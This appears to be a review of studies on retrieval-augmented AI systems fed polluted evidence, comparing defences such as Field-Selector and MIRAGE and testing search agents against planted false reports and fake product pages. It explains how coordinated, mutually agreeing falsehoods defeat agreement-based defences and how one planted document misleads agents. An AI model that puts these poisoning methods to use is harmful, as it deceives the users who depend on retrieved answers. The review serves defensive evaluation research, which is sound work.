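A system that always uses the retrieved evidence gets all the benefit of clean evidence and all the harm of polluted evidence, while a system that never retrieves gets neither. A defence is worth running only if it performs better than both of these simple policies.

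Eletter and colleagues summarise each method in QIMG-7 by its balanced score, the average of its scores on clean and polluted text. GPT-4o mini's multimodal answers, which always use the evidence, have a balanced score of 0.699, compared with 0.766 for its no-evidence answers. Switching retrieval off therefore beats ordinary RAG on this measure, so researchers who compared a defence only with ordinary RAG could report a large gain for a method that ignores its evidence. The drop in score from clean to polluted text is an even worse guide, because a method that never retrieves shows almost no drop.

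A defence that only switches between the text-only answer and the no-evidence answer can gain at most about 0.08 over never retrieving. A perfect detector would return the text-only answer when the text is clean and the no-evidence answer when it is polluted. It would score about 0.84, the average of 0.920 for text-only answers with clean text and 0.765 for answers without evidence.

The balanced score gives both conditions equal weight, as if half of all searches returned nothing but false text. If the share is p instead, then

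average score = (1 − p) × clean score + p × polluted score

With QIMG-7's averages, always using the evidence beats never using it when p is below about 34 percent. p must be above about 9 percent for Field-Selector, the defence with the highest balanced score, to beat always using the evidence. In a search system that rarely returns polluted text, the defence could cause more errors than it prevents.

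### How the QIMG-7 defences choose an answer

The defences all start from the same no-evidence, text-only and multimodal answers, and differ in how they choose among them.

Answer consensus compares the wording of the three answers and returns the one most similar to the other two, without using the evidence. It fails because the text-only and multimodal answers draw on the same five passages and usually resemble each other, whether the passages are true or false. *TriShieldRAG* (Mohanty, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar weakness when three models from different companies answered from the same retrieved documents. Agreement between the models reached 0.96 while the attack succeeded almost 99 percent of the time.

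The cascaded router makes two extra calls to GPT-4o mini. The first checks whether the passages and the image's title, caption and source page look consistent and trustworthy. If not, the router returns the no-evidence answer. Otherwise, the second call chooses among the three answers. On an earlier development version of the benchmark, the full router averaged 0.818 with clean text and 0.726 with polluted text. The second call alone scored 0.917 with clean text and 0.631 with polluted text, which gives it a slightly higher balanced score than the full router (0.774 against 0.772), although Eletter and colleagues write that neither call alone matches the full router.

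TextTrust makes one call to GPT-4o mini, which labels the text as trustworthy, conflicting, weak or suspicious. TextTrust returns the text-only answer if the label is "trustworthy" and the no-evidence answer otherwise.

Field-Selector adds more information to the same idea:

1. GPT-4o mini receives the question, the passages, the image's title and caption, and all three answers.
2. It gives the text one of the same four labels and proposes an answer to use.
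3. If the label is "conflicting", "weak" or "suspicious", a program returns the no-evidence answer, whatever the model proposed.
4. Otherwise, the program returns the proposed answer. It falls back on the no-evidence answer if the proposal is missing or unusable.

A variant called Soft-Conductor can also write a new answer from the claims that the model judges reliable, though it rarely does.

The last column of the table shows how far Field-Selector's balanced score exceeds each alternative, with 95 percent intervals.

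| Method | Clean text | Polluted text | Balanced | Field-Selector's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always use text and image | 0.908 | 0.490 | 0.699 | 0.117 (0.083 to 0.151) |
| Never use evidence | 0.768 | 0.765 | 0.766 | 0.050 (0.027 to 0.072) |
| Answer consensus | 0.908 | 0.481 | 0.695 | No interval published |
| Cascaded router | 0.858 | 0.730 | 0.794 | 0.022 (0.003 to 0.041) |
| TextTrust | 0.836 | 0.765 | 0.800 | 0.015 (−0.006 to 0.036) |
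| Soft-Conductor | 0.875 | 0.732 | 0.804 | 0.012 (0.002 to 0.019) |
| Field-Selector | 0.881 | 0.751 | 0.816 | |

Field-Selector clearly beats both trivial policies. Its lead over TextTrust could be due to chance, since the interval includes zero. The two differ mainly on clean text, where Field-Selector scores 0.045 higher (interval 0.015 to 0.080). Field-Selector keeps about three quarters of the benefit of clean passages, while TextTrust keeps less than half because it rejects too much clean text. TextTrust is much cheaper, at an estimated $0.23 per thousand questions against $1.14 for Field-Selector.

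All the defences may look slightly better than they are. Eletter and colleagues used the development version to choose their methods, so any overlap between its questions and the final 110 would favour the methods they chose.

### What the polluted score measures

With polluted text, Field-Selector returned the no-evidence answer in 98.9 percent of rows and TextTrust in all of them. Their polluted scores therefore measure almost entirely how well GPT-4o mini answers from memory, because passages have no effect on the answer once a gate has rejected them.

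This is why TextTrust scores 0.951 with polluted text on LongFact but only 0.588 on FAVA, although it rejected every polluted set in both. On questions about the invented companies in *DRNOISE*, an equally good detector would leave the model with nothing to answer from, so the model could at best abstain, which scores only 0.25 on QIMG-7's scale.

The balanced scores for each dataset show where the defences add something.

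| Dataset | Never use evidence | TextTrust | Field-Selector | Field-Selector's gain over no evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | 0.959 | 0.961 | 0.973 | +0.014 |
| AlpacaFact | 0.867 | 0.875 | 0.846 | −0.021 |
| Biography | 0.634 | 0.694 | 0.738 | +0.104 |
| FAVA | 0.605 | 0.672 | 0.706 | +0.101 |

Nearly all of Field-Selector's gain comes from Biography and FAVA, where the model has less stored knowledge and clean passages help more. On AlpacaFact, Field-Selector does worse than a system with no retrieval.

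Part of the AlpacaFact result looks like noise in the scoring. With polluted text, Field-Selector scores 0.808 on AlpacaFact, and the no-evidence answers score 0.880. Over 160 rows, that gap is equivalent to 11 or 12 answers dropping from a score of 1 to 0. But Field-Selector returned something other than the no-evidence answer in only about 10 polluted-text rows across all four datasets. Unless the two methods used different no-evidence answers, the judge must have given different scores to identical text.

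The gate's error rates avoid this problem. Field-Selector accepted polluted text in 1.1 percent of rows and fell back on the no-evidence answer in 19.1 percent of clean-text rows. Some of those fallbacks were reasonable, because a few of the clean sets are off topic or contradictory. Neither rate depends directly on how well the model answers from memory, so both are easier to compare across datasets than the support score.

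### Falsehood or a trace of the rewriting?

Because the gates detect pollution this well, it is important to know what they are detecting. In both stages of the cascaded router, GPT-4o mini is prompted to ignore its own world knowledge and judge only the evidence. A model that followed this instruction could not reject a passage for wrongly placing Versailles in Lyon, but it could still notice contradictions between passages or signs of rewriting. Field-Selector can also compare the passages with the no-evidence answer.

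Eletter and colleagues publish explanations for four routing decisions. Two cite conflicting text, two cite text that lacks the information needed, and none identifies a claim in the passages as false. The explanations therefore fit a check of consistency and relevance better than a check of truth. This is only weak evidence, because a model's stated reason isn't always the real cause of its decision.

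In an experiment on LongFact, Field-Selector's resistance to polluted evidence depended mainly on asking the model directly about the text. When Eletter and colleagues removed the text-reliability label from the prompt, the polluted score fell from 0.958 to 0.720. Removing any other field changed the score by at most 0.012. Without the label, the program followed the model's proposed answer, which GPT-4o mini evidently often based on the false text.

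Researchers could find out what a gate relies on by testing it with accurate rewrites and with falsehoods that match across passages, two of the controls described earlier. The table shows how each type of gate should respond.

| What the gate relies on | Accurate rewrites | Matching falsehoods, famous subject | Matching falsehoods, obscure subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs of machine rewriting | Reject | Reject | Reject |
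| Contradictions between passages | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| The model's own knowledge | Accept | Reject | Accept |

Only the gate in the bottom row detects falsehood, and it can do so only when the model could answer correctly without retrieval, which is when retrieval is least useful.

### The same defences with other models

Eletter and colleagues repeated the test with three more models, each writing its own answers and running its own gates. GPT-4o mini judged all the results.

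| Model and method | Clean text | Polluted text | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, always use evidence | 0.908 | 0.490 | 0.699 |
| GPT-4o mini, Field-Selector | 0.881 | 0.751 | 0.816 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, always use evidence | 0.880 | 0.504 | 0.692 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, Field-Selector | 0.861 | 0.709 | 0.785 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, always use evidence | 0.845 | 0.287 | 0.566 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Field-Selector | 0.611 | 0.607 | 0.609 |
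| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, always use evidence | 0.633 | 0.376 | 0.505 |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, Field-Selector | 0.748 | 0.255 | 0.501 |

Qwen's drop from clean to polluted text almost disappears with Field-Selector, but its clean score falls by 0.234. A gate that rejects almost all evidence would also give nearly equal scores with clean and polluted text, because the model would almost always answer without evidence. The published comparison omits the no-evidence scores for the three added models, so it doesn't show whether any of them scores higher with Field-Selector than with no evidence.

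For Llama, routing made the polluted results worse. Field-Selector lowered the polluted score from 0.376 to 0.255, and the cascaded router lowered it to 0.257. But Field-Selector raised the clean score by 0.115. The most likely explanation is that Llama's gate accepted most text and selected the text-only answer, which is better than the multimodal one when the passages are true and worse when they are false.

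All four models are small and date from 2024 or 2025. Newer models may assess evidence more accurately, and they can probably answer more questions from memory, which would raise the fallback score even if the gate didn't improve. Only a new run that reports acceptance rates and no-evidence scores could separate these two effects.

### MIRAGE's graph of claims

The defences in QIMG-7 accept or reject all five passages together. In *MIRAGE*, Eletter and colleagues try to keep the good parts of a mixed set. Their method assumes that true claims tend to agree across sources and false ones tend to conflict.

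1. A program splits the passages into sentences and treats each sentence as a claim.
2. It pairs claims from different passages that share many words. A small model trained to compare sentences then labels each pair as supporting, contradicting or neither.
3. For the eight claims with the highest retrieval scores, the program looks for opposing evidence by adding words such as "myth" and "retraction" to a new search.
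4. It scores every claim and drops those that fit badly with the rest.
5. A gate checks the number of web domains and the share of contradictions among the remaining claims. If they pass, the model answers from those claims alone. If they fail, it answers from memory.

The score in step 4 is

claim score = ln(1 + n) + 0.5t + 0.3r

Here n is the number of claims that support the claim being scored, t is a trust value for its web domain (0.9 for Wikipedia, 0.5 for an ordinary .com site), and r is the passage's retrieval score relative to the highest one. The program then looks for the set of claims with the highest total, which is the sum of the claim scores and the weights of the supporting links, minus the weights of the contradicting links.

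The results below are averages over four datasets on the paper's 0-to-100 factuality measure. In each pair, the first figure is for ordinary RAG and the second is for the defence.

| Model | No retrieval | Clean | Half polluted | Fully polluted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 75.88 | 85.32 / 87.56 | 53.88 / 83.43 | 39.87 / 78.00 |
| GPT-5 mini | 70.33 | 82.69 / 83.57 | 54.40 / 80.52 | 37.69 / 73.70 |
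| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.62 | 70.64 / 76.36 | 41.71 / 71.91 | 25.11 / 70.34 |

Eletter and colleagues also tested ten earlier defences with GPT-4o mini. All ten scored below the same model without retrieval on every dataset, with both half and full pollution. Several look useful when compared with ordinary RAG, so whether a defence appears to work depends heavily on the baseline.

### Why mixed evidence is the harder test

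When every passage is false, a defence can hardly do better than reject them all. The *MIRAGE* gate did that, so its score of 78.00 with GPT-4o mini again measures how well the model answers from memory. The defence beats the no-retrieval baseline by about 2 points, but Eletter and colleagues acknowledge that the gain can't come from using evidence. When the gate rejects the passages, the model gets a different prompt, which tells it to avoid speculation and be explicit about uncertainty.

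With half the passages false, rejecting all the evidence would again score about 78, but the defence scores 83.43. The extra 5 points presumably come from the evidence it kept. The gate accepted 48.6 percent of the mixed sets, and if the rejected questions averaged 78, the accepted ones averaged about 89. The accepted questions may have been easier, but never using evidence could not have produced this gain.

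The search for opposing evidence makes the gain hard to interpret. Without that step, the mixed score falls to 71.04, below the score without retrieval. Eletter and colleagues say that the search uses the same retriever, but they don't say whether it returns original or falsified passages in the polluted conditions. If it returns originals, the program can check a false claim against the text it was made from, an advantage that ordinary RAG doesn't have and a real system might not have. This could help explain why, on FAVA, the defence scored 91.59 with half the passages false and 90.80 with none. A fair comparison would give ordinary RAG the same additional passages.

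The false passages may have lost their web addresses, as suspected earlier, and this could help here too. A claim with no address gets a trust value of 0.4, so these passages would start at a disadvantage.

### When the false passages agree

A method that rewards agreement can fail badly when an attacker repeats one falsehood. Suppose five passages say when the fictional Harrow Point Lighthouse opened. Two give the true year, 1874, and three are false. Every passage comes from a different .com site and has the top retrieval score, and every link between claims has a weight of 1.

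If the false passages give three different years, each false claim has no support and scores 0.55, while each true claim has one supporter and scores 1.24. Keeping only the two true claims gives the highest total, about 3.5, so the defence works.

If all three false passages say 1894, each false claim has two supporters and scores 1.65. Keeping only the false claims now gives a total of 7.9, compared with 3.5 for the true ones and 5.4 for all five, so the program drops both true claims. The false claims come from three domains and don't contradict each other, so they pass the gate and appear in the prompt as "verified claims", without the true date that an undefended model would also have seen.

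In *Consistency Is the Attack Surface*, Li, Guo and Xu (2026) tested this kind of attack on RobustRAG and ReliabilityRAG, two other defences that rely on agreement. For each question, they inserted up to three passages that supported the same wrong answer in different words, and the model read the five highest-ranked passages. The attack succeeded 22.8 percent of the time when one false passage reached the model, 51.9 percent when two did and 59.1 percent when all three did. The defences also lowered accuracy with clean evidence from 32.8 to 21.6 percent.

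CoordGuard, a method proposed by Li and colleagues, treats close agreement as a warning sign and removes a group of passages that closely resemble both one another and the question. In its strictest mode, it cut the attack's success rate from 57.6 to 16.7 percent but reduced clean accuracy to 19.2 percent, because true passages about the same fact also resemble one another. A more cautious version kept clean accuracy at 31.5 percent but let the attack succeed 33.1 percent of the time.

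False passages can agree with each other just as true ones can, so a defence needs information from outside the retrieved text. *Cordon-MAS* (2026) suggests records of where a document came from, the authority of its source, or a verified knowledge base.

Testing a defence that judges sources requires a different paired design. Giving the clean and polluted versions of a passage the same web address is the right control for measuring the effect of falsehood, but it prevents the defence from telling them apart by source. Researchers would need false passages from the kinds of sites that publish them, and some from reputable sites to test how the defence responds when a trusted source is wrong.

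## Do the findings hold for subtle pollution and for systems that search for themselves?

QIMG-7 and *MIRAGE* give the model a fixed set of passages, so they measure what pollution does after a search has returned it. In everyday use, harm also depends on how often searches return polluted text. For a system that searches once and then answers,

average harm = share of questions with polluted results × average harm on those questions

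In QIMG-7, GPT-4o mini's multimodal answers score 0.276 lower with polluted text than with no evidence. If one search in twenty returned text like that, the average harm over all questions would be about 0.014.

An attack's success can depend mainly on the share of search results that are polluted. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) describes attacks on Co-STORM, a system that researches topics on the web. The false text entered the system's notes every time a search returned the page containing it, so the attack's success depended largely on how often searches returned that page.

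When an agent runs its own searches, the evidence it sees is not fixed in advance. A false page may lead the agent to stop searching, while further searches may turn up a correction or more false pages. A test with stored passages does not measure these effects.

### Does a subtle error do less harm than an obvious one?

RAGStress (October 2026) varies how obvious the errors are. Yang and colleagues took 700 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and asked five models each question under 15 conditions. In three of these, the models received no retrieved documents, only clean documents, or an unfiltered mix of every version of the documents. The other twelve covered four kinds of corruption, each at three levels of severity.

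The subtle version of factual corruption gives the most tempting wrong option as the answer, while the obvious version gives a clearly worse one. Contradiction injection adds a false statement, which is hedged in the subtle version and blunt in the obvious one. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Factual, subtle | Factual, moderate | Factual, obvious | Contradiction, subtle | Contradiction, moderate | Contradiction, obvious |
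|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.4 | 52.9 | 52.4 | 55.7 | 41.1 | 56.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 74.9 | 73.3 | 75.9 | 89.1 | 88.4 | 90.1 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 51.1 | 50.4 | 49.6 | 67.1 | 59.7 | 68.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 30.6 | 29.9 | 29.3 | 44.9 | 35.7 | 45.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.4 | 25.4 | 27.7 | 38.0 | 23.1 | 33.9 |

With factual corruption, severity makes almost no difference. No model's scores vary by more than 3 points across the three levels. This is surprising, because in *ClashEval* models followed a document less often the further its answer was from the truth. The format may explain the difference, since a RAGStress document names a letter, which a model can copy without considering what it stands for. The obvious errors may also not be very obvious, since Claude 3 Haiku was instructed to write them and nobody checked the severity levels with human readers.

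Contradictions show a stranger pattern, with the moderate version doing the most harm for four of the five models. Yang and colleagues warn that chance could explain some of the gaps between moderate and obvious contradictions, but that seems unlikely given their figures. The smallest of the four gaps, DeepSeek R1's, is 8.4 points, with a 95 percent interval of about 3 to 13 points even if the two conditions are treated as separate samples of 700 questions.

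That interval only accounts for uncertainty from the choice of questions, though. One model wrote all the moderate contradictions from one set of instructions, so the dip could be due more to the wording of those instructions than to moderate errors in general. Repeating the test with a second set of instructions or a different generating model would help settle this.

Corruption may also change which documents the search finds. Yang and colleagues define a check for this, the share of questions for which the retriever returns nothing, but publish no figures for it. The check would probably miss the problem anyway, because each filter leaves about 14,000 documents and the retriever can nearly always find five of them. It would be more useful to measure how often those five include the document about the question.

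The answering prompt is neutral and doesn't tell the model to distrust the documents or point out conflicts. This is a reasonable way to test default behaviour, but Yang and colleagues didn't also run a version with a warning, so their results can't show how much of the harm a warning would prevent.

### Similar drops with different amounts of harm

RAGStress includes a no-retrieval condition, so its drops can be split into lost benefit and harm, as QIMG-7's can. The last three columns below are calculated from the published percentages, with factual corruption averaged over the three severities.

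| Model | No retrieval | Clean | Factual corruption | Drop | Lost benefit | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86.7 | 99.4 | 52.2 | 47.2 | 12.7 | 34.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.6 | 99.7 | 74.7 | 25.0 | 21.1 | 3.9 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 77.1 | 99.9 | 50.4 | 49.5 | 22.8 | 26.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 83.1 | 100.0 | 29.9 | 70.1 | 16.9 | 53.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42.3 | 98.6 | 27.2 | 71.4 | 56.3 | 15.1 |

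Llama 3.1 8B has the largest drop, but nearly four fifths of it is lost benefit. The clean documents state the correct option outright, and retrieving them raises Llama's score by 56.3 points. It loses that gain when the documents are polluted. The remaining 15.1 points are harm, because Llama scores that much lower with polluted documents than with none.

Qwen3-32B's drop is about the same size, but it could answer 83.1 percent of the questions without retrieval, and false documents put it 53.2 points below that. This is the more worrying result for someone deciding whether to connect a model to an unreliable collection.

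The low harm for Claude Opus 4.6 may be partly a scoring artefact. Without retrieval, it surprisingly scores 8 points below Claude Sonnet 4, an older and smaller model. The scoring program takes the first A, B, C or D in a response as the answer. If it doesn't require the letter to stand alone, it would count a response beginning "Based on" as B, and a model that explains itself before answering would lose marks. If Opus could answer 90 percent of the questions without retrieval, and its other scores are right, the harm would be about 15 points instead of 4.

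The unfiltered condition is less harsh than its share of corrupted documents suggests. These make up about 79 percent of what the retriever returns, yet Opus scores 95.0, DeepSeek R1 91.3 and Llama 74.7, all well above their scores without retrieval. Sonnet 4 and Qwen score 82.4 and 81.6, slightly below theirs. Six of the twelve corrupted versions of each document still give the right letter, because they only contain a mistyped number or some off-topic sentences. Only three give a wrong letter without the right one, so the retrieved evidence as a whole probably favours the right answer.

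### Misleading posts that nobody edited

Exam documents with a changed letter differ greatly from what people write online. *Worse than Zero-shot?* (Zeng, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) introduced RAGuard, a benchmark with naturally occurring text. It contains 2,648 claims by US presidential candidates, each with a true or false verdict from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. The researchers searched Reddit for posts related to each claim and collected 16,331 documents.

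GPT-4 then judged each claim using one post at a time. The post got the label "supporting" if the verdict was right, "misleading" if it was wrong, and "unrelated" if GPT-4 classed the post as irrelevant. About 16 percent of the posts are supporting, 11 percent misleading and 73 percent unrelated.

Misleading posts rarely contain explicit falsehoods. One misled a model because it described the start of the COVID pandemic, while the claim was about 2010. Another expressed a doubt that the model treated as a fact. Such posts fit *MIRAGE*'s definition of its "misleading" family better than most of the rewrites printed under that name.

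The table shows each model's accuracy in percent. For the middle two columns, a retriever searched the whole collection. For the last column, the researchers supplied posts labelled as misleading.

| Model | No retrieval | One retrieved post | Five retrieved posts | Misleading posts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 56.9 | 52.7 | 49.7 | 44.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 62.5 | 59.4 | 61.4 | 36.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 64.0 | 59.1 | 58.9 | 26.9 |
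| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 61.1 | 56.7 | 57.6 | 30.6 |
| GPT-4o | 67.3 | 64.8 | 65.9 | 46.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 74.5 | 70.1 | 68.6 | 36.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 70.0 | 66.9 | 57.8 | 38.3 |
| o4-mini | 63.7 | 62.8 | 63.1 | 33.4 |

Retrieval made every model less accurate, but retrieving one post lowered accuracy by at most 5 points, probably because most searches didn't return anything misleading. The retriever returned a misleading post for 21.3 percent of claims when it fetched one post, and for 44.8 percent when it fetched five.

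With these rates, we can work backwards through the formula at the start of this section to estimate each model's loss on claims with a misleading post. If the whole loss from a single post came from the 21.3 percent of claims where that post was misleading, GPT-4o lost about 12 points on those claims and Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 21. These estimates are rough because supporting posts will have offset some of the loss and unrelated posts may have added to it.

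RAGuard is more realistic than a paired test, and it estimates how often a search returns misleading text, at least within a collection of political Reddit posts. But its posts have no clean counterparts, which makes the last column hard to interpret. Only 788 of the 2,648 claims have a misleading post, while the no-retrieval column covers every claim. The two columns therefore cover different sets of claims, and the 788 may be harder.

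The labels make this worse, because a post counts as misleading if GPT-4 gave the wrong verdict after reading it, and the labelling procedure doesn't check whether GPT-4 would have been right without it. A harmless post could therefore be labelled misleading if it is about a claim that models tend to get wrong anyway. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash agreed fairly well with GPT-4's labels on a sample, with kappas of 0.789 and 0.650. So the labels aren't peculiar to GPT-4, but the agreement doesn't rule out mislabelling, since all three models may get the same claims wrong.

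Researchers could recover the pairing by working in the opposite direction from *MIRAGE*. They would keep the natural post as the polluted version and edit it to make the clean one, for example by adding a missing date. The two versions would then differ only in what makes the post misleading.

### One false report in a searchable collection

*DRNOISE* (July 2026) keeps the pairing of clean and polluted evidence and lets the agent search. It pollutes the evidence by adding one false report to two chains of true records. Its 100 tasks fall into ten types, such as ranking three candidates, finding the latest qualifying date and adding up costs. The agent can search up to 100 times, and each search returns excerpts from five documents.

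The table gives averages over three runs. The last column gives conditional deference, the measure of false-answer adoption introduced earlier.

| Model | Clean collection | With false report | Drop in points | False-answer adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3% | 26.0% | 70.3 | 72.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7% | 1.0% | 87.7 | 98.1% |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0% | 1.0% | 81.0 | 96.3% |
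| GPT-5.4 | 81.7% | 15.7% | 66.0 | 80.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 13.0% | 5.7% | 7.3 | 61.3% |

A single polluted document lowers the scores of the four capable models by 66 to 88 points. Their clean scores don't predict how often they adopt the planted answer. MiMo v2.5 and GPT-5.4 solve almost the same number of tasks with the clean collection, but MiMo gives the planted answer much more often.

The effect also appeared with a different agent program and a different search method. When GPT-5.4 ran inside another program, MiroFlow, the false report reduced its score from 70 to 22 correct, although the researchers ran this test only once. When BM25 replaced the dense retriever, GPT-5.4 solved only 23 tasks with the clean collection, and it gave the planted answer on all 23 when the false report was present.

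Almost the whole drop counts as lost benefit because the companies and records are invented. That label understates the problem here, since the agents usually gave a specific false answer instead of the right one, when they could have said that the sources disagreed.

### Handed the records or left to find them

The false report lowered GPT-5.4's score by only 9 tasks out of 100 when the model had all the true records in its input, but by 69 when it had to search. These figures come from a single run, so they differ slightly from the averages above. Testing only with fixed evidence would have made the model look fairly robust.

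While searching, the system switched from the right answer to the planted one on 68 tasks. When given all the evidence, including the same false report, it got only 9 tasks wrong, so it must have solved at least 59 of those 68.

Part of the reason may be that GPT-5.4 searched less and found fewer complete chains of true records when the false report was present. It averaged 4.5 searches per task, compared with 7.1 with the clean collection, and found a complete chain for 16 tasks, compared with 45. All 100 polluted runs returned at least one true record, but usually not enough to establish the answer. Only 10 of the 68 tasks where it switched had a complete chain.

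Stopping early can't explain every failure. The researchers read three failed runs closely. In one, the agent stopped after two searches, before it had seen anything that ruled out the planted answer. In another, the agent made more searches than it had in the successful clean run. It read that a supplier's delivery was due at 11:30 and arrived at 12:06, but still named that supplier as the one whose deliveries were all on time.

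*DRNOISE* includes a simple model of how stopping early can mislead an otherwise competent agent. Suppose that disproving the false report takes m further searches and that the agent gives up before each one with probability s. If it accepts the false report whenever it gives up, and always answers correctly once it has the disproof, then

probability of the false answer = 1 − (1 − s)^m

With s = 0.2 and m = 5, the agent gives the false answer 67 percent of the time. Allowing it more searches doesn't help, because it stops searching on its own. The researchers didn't estimate s or m for any real agent, so the model shows how an agent could fail but doesn't establish that GPT-5.4 fails this way.

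The two settings differ in more than the number of true records the model sees. When the model is handed the records, it doesn't search, so it doesn't see the unrelated documents that searches return. Those differences may account for some of the 60-point gap.

### What makes the false report persuasive?

The researchers changed the false report, the true evidence and the instructions one at a time, again with GPT-5.4. As before, they measured adoption on the tasks solved with the clean collection, which numbered 81 in this run.

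| Change to the polluted condition | Correct, of 100 | False-answer adoption |
|---|---|---|
| None (false report appears as a trade review) | 12 | 84.0% |
| False report appears as an anonymous forum post | 35 | 54.3% |
| False report appears as an official audit | 12 | 82.7% |
| A direct true report replaces one chain of records | 63 | 35.8% |
| Prompt asks the agent to verify its answer | 28 | 69.1% |
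| Prompt warns against trusting summaries | 67 | 19.8% |
| Prompt requires two supporting records | 64 | 21.0% |

The false claim was no more persuasive when it came from a more authoritative source, but it was less persuasive when it came from a forum post. The forum post was also hedged, so the agent may have discounted it because of its uncertain tone rather than its origin. Still, GPT-5.4 accepted the anonymous poster's claim on more than half of the tasks it could solve.

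The direct true report tests the earlier concern that the false document stated its answer more directly than the true evidence did. When a true document stated its answer just as plainly, GPT-5.4 solved 63 tasks instead of 12, so the original drop was largely due to the false answer being easier to use. The agent still gave the planted answer on 29 of the 81 tasks, even though a direct report and a chain of records both supported the true one.

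Of the three prompts, only the first resembles something a company could write without knowing the attack, and it helped least. The other two tell the agent to prefer individual records to summaries, and in *DRNOISE* the records are true and the summaries are false. An agent with those instructions might do worse on a question where the summary is right and a record contains an error. Still, the large improvement shows that GPT-5.4 can find and use the records when told to, so its default search habits are a big part of the problem.

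### Does searching make things better or worse?

A second paired test gives similar results with older models. In *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) used GPT-5 to generate four small artificial webs containing 15,476 articles in total. They asked 587 questions about these invented worlds, ten times each. In the polluted condition, one false article appeared at the top of the agent's first search. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1 to 18.2 percent, o3's from 48.4 to 16.7, o1's from 39.0 to 8.4 and GPT-4o's from 27.2 to 3.8. The two smallest models, o4-mini and o1-mini, failed almost every question in both conditions.

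Even in the clean condition, the artificial webs contained unreliable sites and false articles, so these drops measure the effect of adding one more false article, written for the question's topic and placed where the agent would see it first. As in *DRNOISE*, the effect may be larger because the false article answers the question directly, while no single true article gives the complete answer.

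GPT-5 searched about as much with the false article present (6.61 tool calls per question) as without it (6.45). People using the same search tool scored 98 percent without the false article and 93 percent with it, but Shah and Ozgur tested only a small sample of questions from one world. They suggest that agents give too much weight to the top result, although they placed the false article only in that position. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Is Deep Research Reliable?* that search rank had little influence on whether research agents adopted a false conclusion.

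Zhu and colleagues also found that models could identify the misleading material when asked to check it separately, but research agents adopted its conclusions in their reports. GPT-4o mini showed the same gap in QIMG-7.

More searching seems to help in a shopping task. Bi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning*, asked ten models for product recommendations in September 2026. The clean web had 72,039 real pages, and the polluted versions added 770 pages promoting invented brands. The same false claim was presented at three levels of subtlety. The first was a bare assertion, the second placed the claim inside an ordinary-looking guide or ranking, and the third added apparent proof such as test reports, certificates and customer ratings.

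The table shows how often an agent recommended an invented brand after seeing it. In the last column, the agent's prompt included an instruction to be cautious about its sources.

| Model | Bare claim | In an ordinary guide | With apparent proof | With apparent proof, cautious prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 29.7% | 38.6% | 51.6% | 33.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3% | 47.6% | 46.8% | 42.9% |
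| Kimi K3 | 37.5% | 32.3% | 35.9% | 18.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 54.7% | 50.0% | 60.9% | 39.1% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 59.4% | 63.8% | 65.1% | 46.8% |
| MiniMax M3 | 43.8% | 37.7% | 40.3% | 38.1% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 26.6% | 45.2% | 31.7% | 23.4% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 59.7% | 59.3% | 69.4% | 60.3% |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 53.1% | 67.7% | 64.5% | 48.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 35.9% | 37.7% | 43.8% | 37.5% |
| Average | 43.4% | 48.0% | 51.0% | 38.8% |

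Because the brands don't exist, an agent searching the clean web has no reason to recommend them. The clean rate is effectively zero, so the whole percentage can count as an effect of the false pages.

Subtler pollution does more harm on average, but the increase is modest and some models don't show it. Eight of the ten rates in the first column are multiples of 1/64, which suggests that agents usually encountered an invented brand on about 64 of the 120 questions. With so few questions, each rate could easily be off by 10 points, so the averages are more reliable than the individual rows.

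Subtlety had a clearer effect on whether agents noticed the problem. A judging model, GPT-5.5, rated how well they recognised unreliable evidence on a scale from 0 to 2. With the standard prompt, the average fell from 1.02 for bare claims to 0.33 for claims with apparent proof. Agents also sought independent evidence about the brand in only about 2 percent of cases with the standard prompt and 17 percent with the cautious one.

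Bi and colleagues compared letting Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-27B search freely with giving them a fixed set of pages from a single search. With either prompt, both models recommended fewer invented brands when they could keep searching. This seems to contradict *DRNOISE*, where searching made GPT-5.4 far more vulnerable.

The likely explanation is what the fixed evidence contained. In *DRNOISE*, it included every true record, so an agent that searched could only end up with less. Bi and colleagues' fixed set held only what one search returned, so an agent that kept searching could find more. Fixed evidence can therefore understate the harm to a searching agent if it is more complete than what the agent would collect, and overstate it if it is less complete. QIMG-7's polluted condition contains no intact true text, so an agent able to look elsewhere might well do better than the benchmark suggests.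 But it might not look, since these agents did little independent checking.

### Polluted web results in 2026

Bi and colleagues also describe a real-world case. In March 2026, the team behind a televised consumer investigation invented a fitness tracker called Apollo-9 and posted many fake expert reviews, rankings and customer testimonials online. Several chatbots then listed it among their top choices when asked to recommend a smart health bracelet. Because the product didn't exist, the planted pages are the only plausible source. The cause is seldom this clear with a false rumour already in circulation, because a chatbot might have learned it in training.

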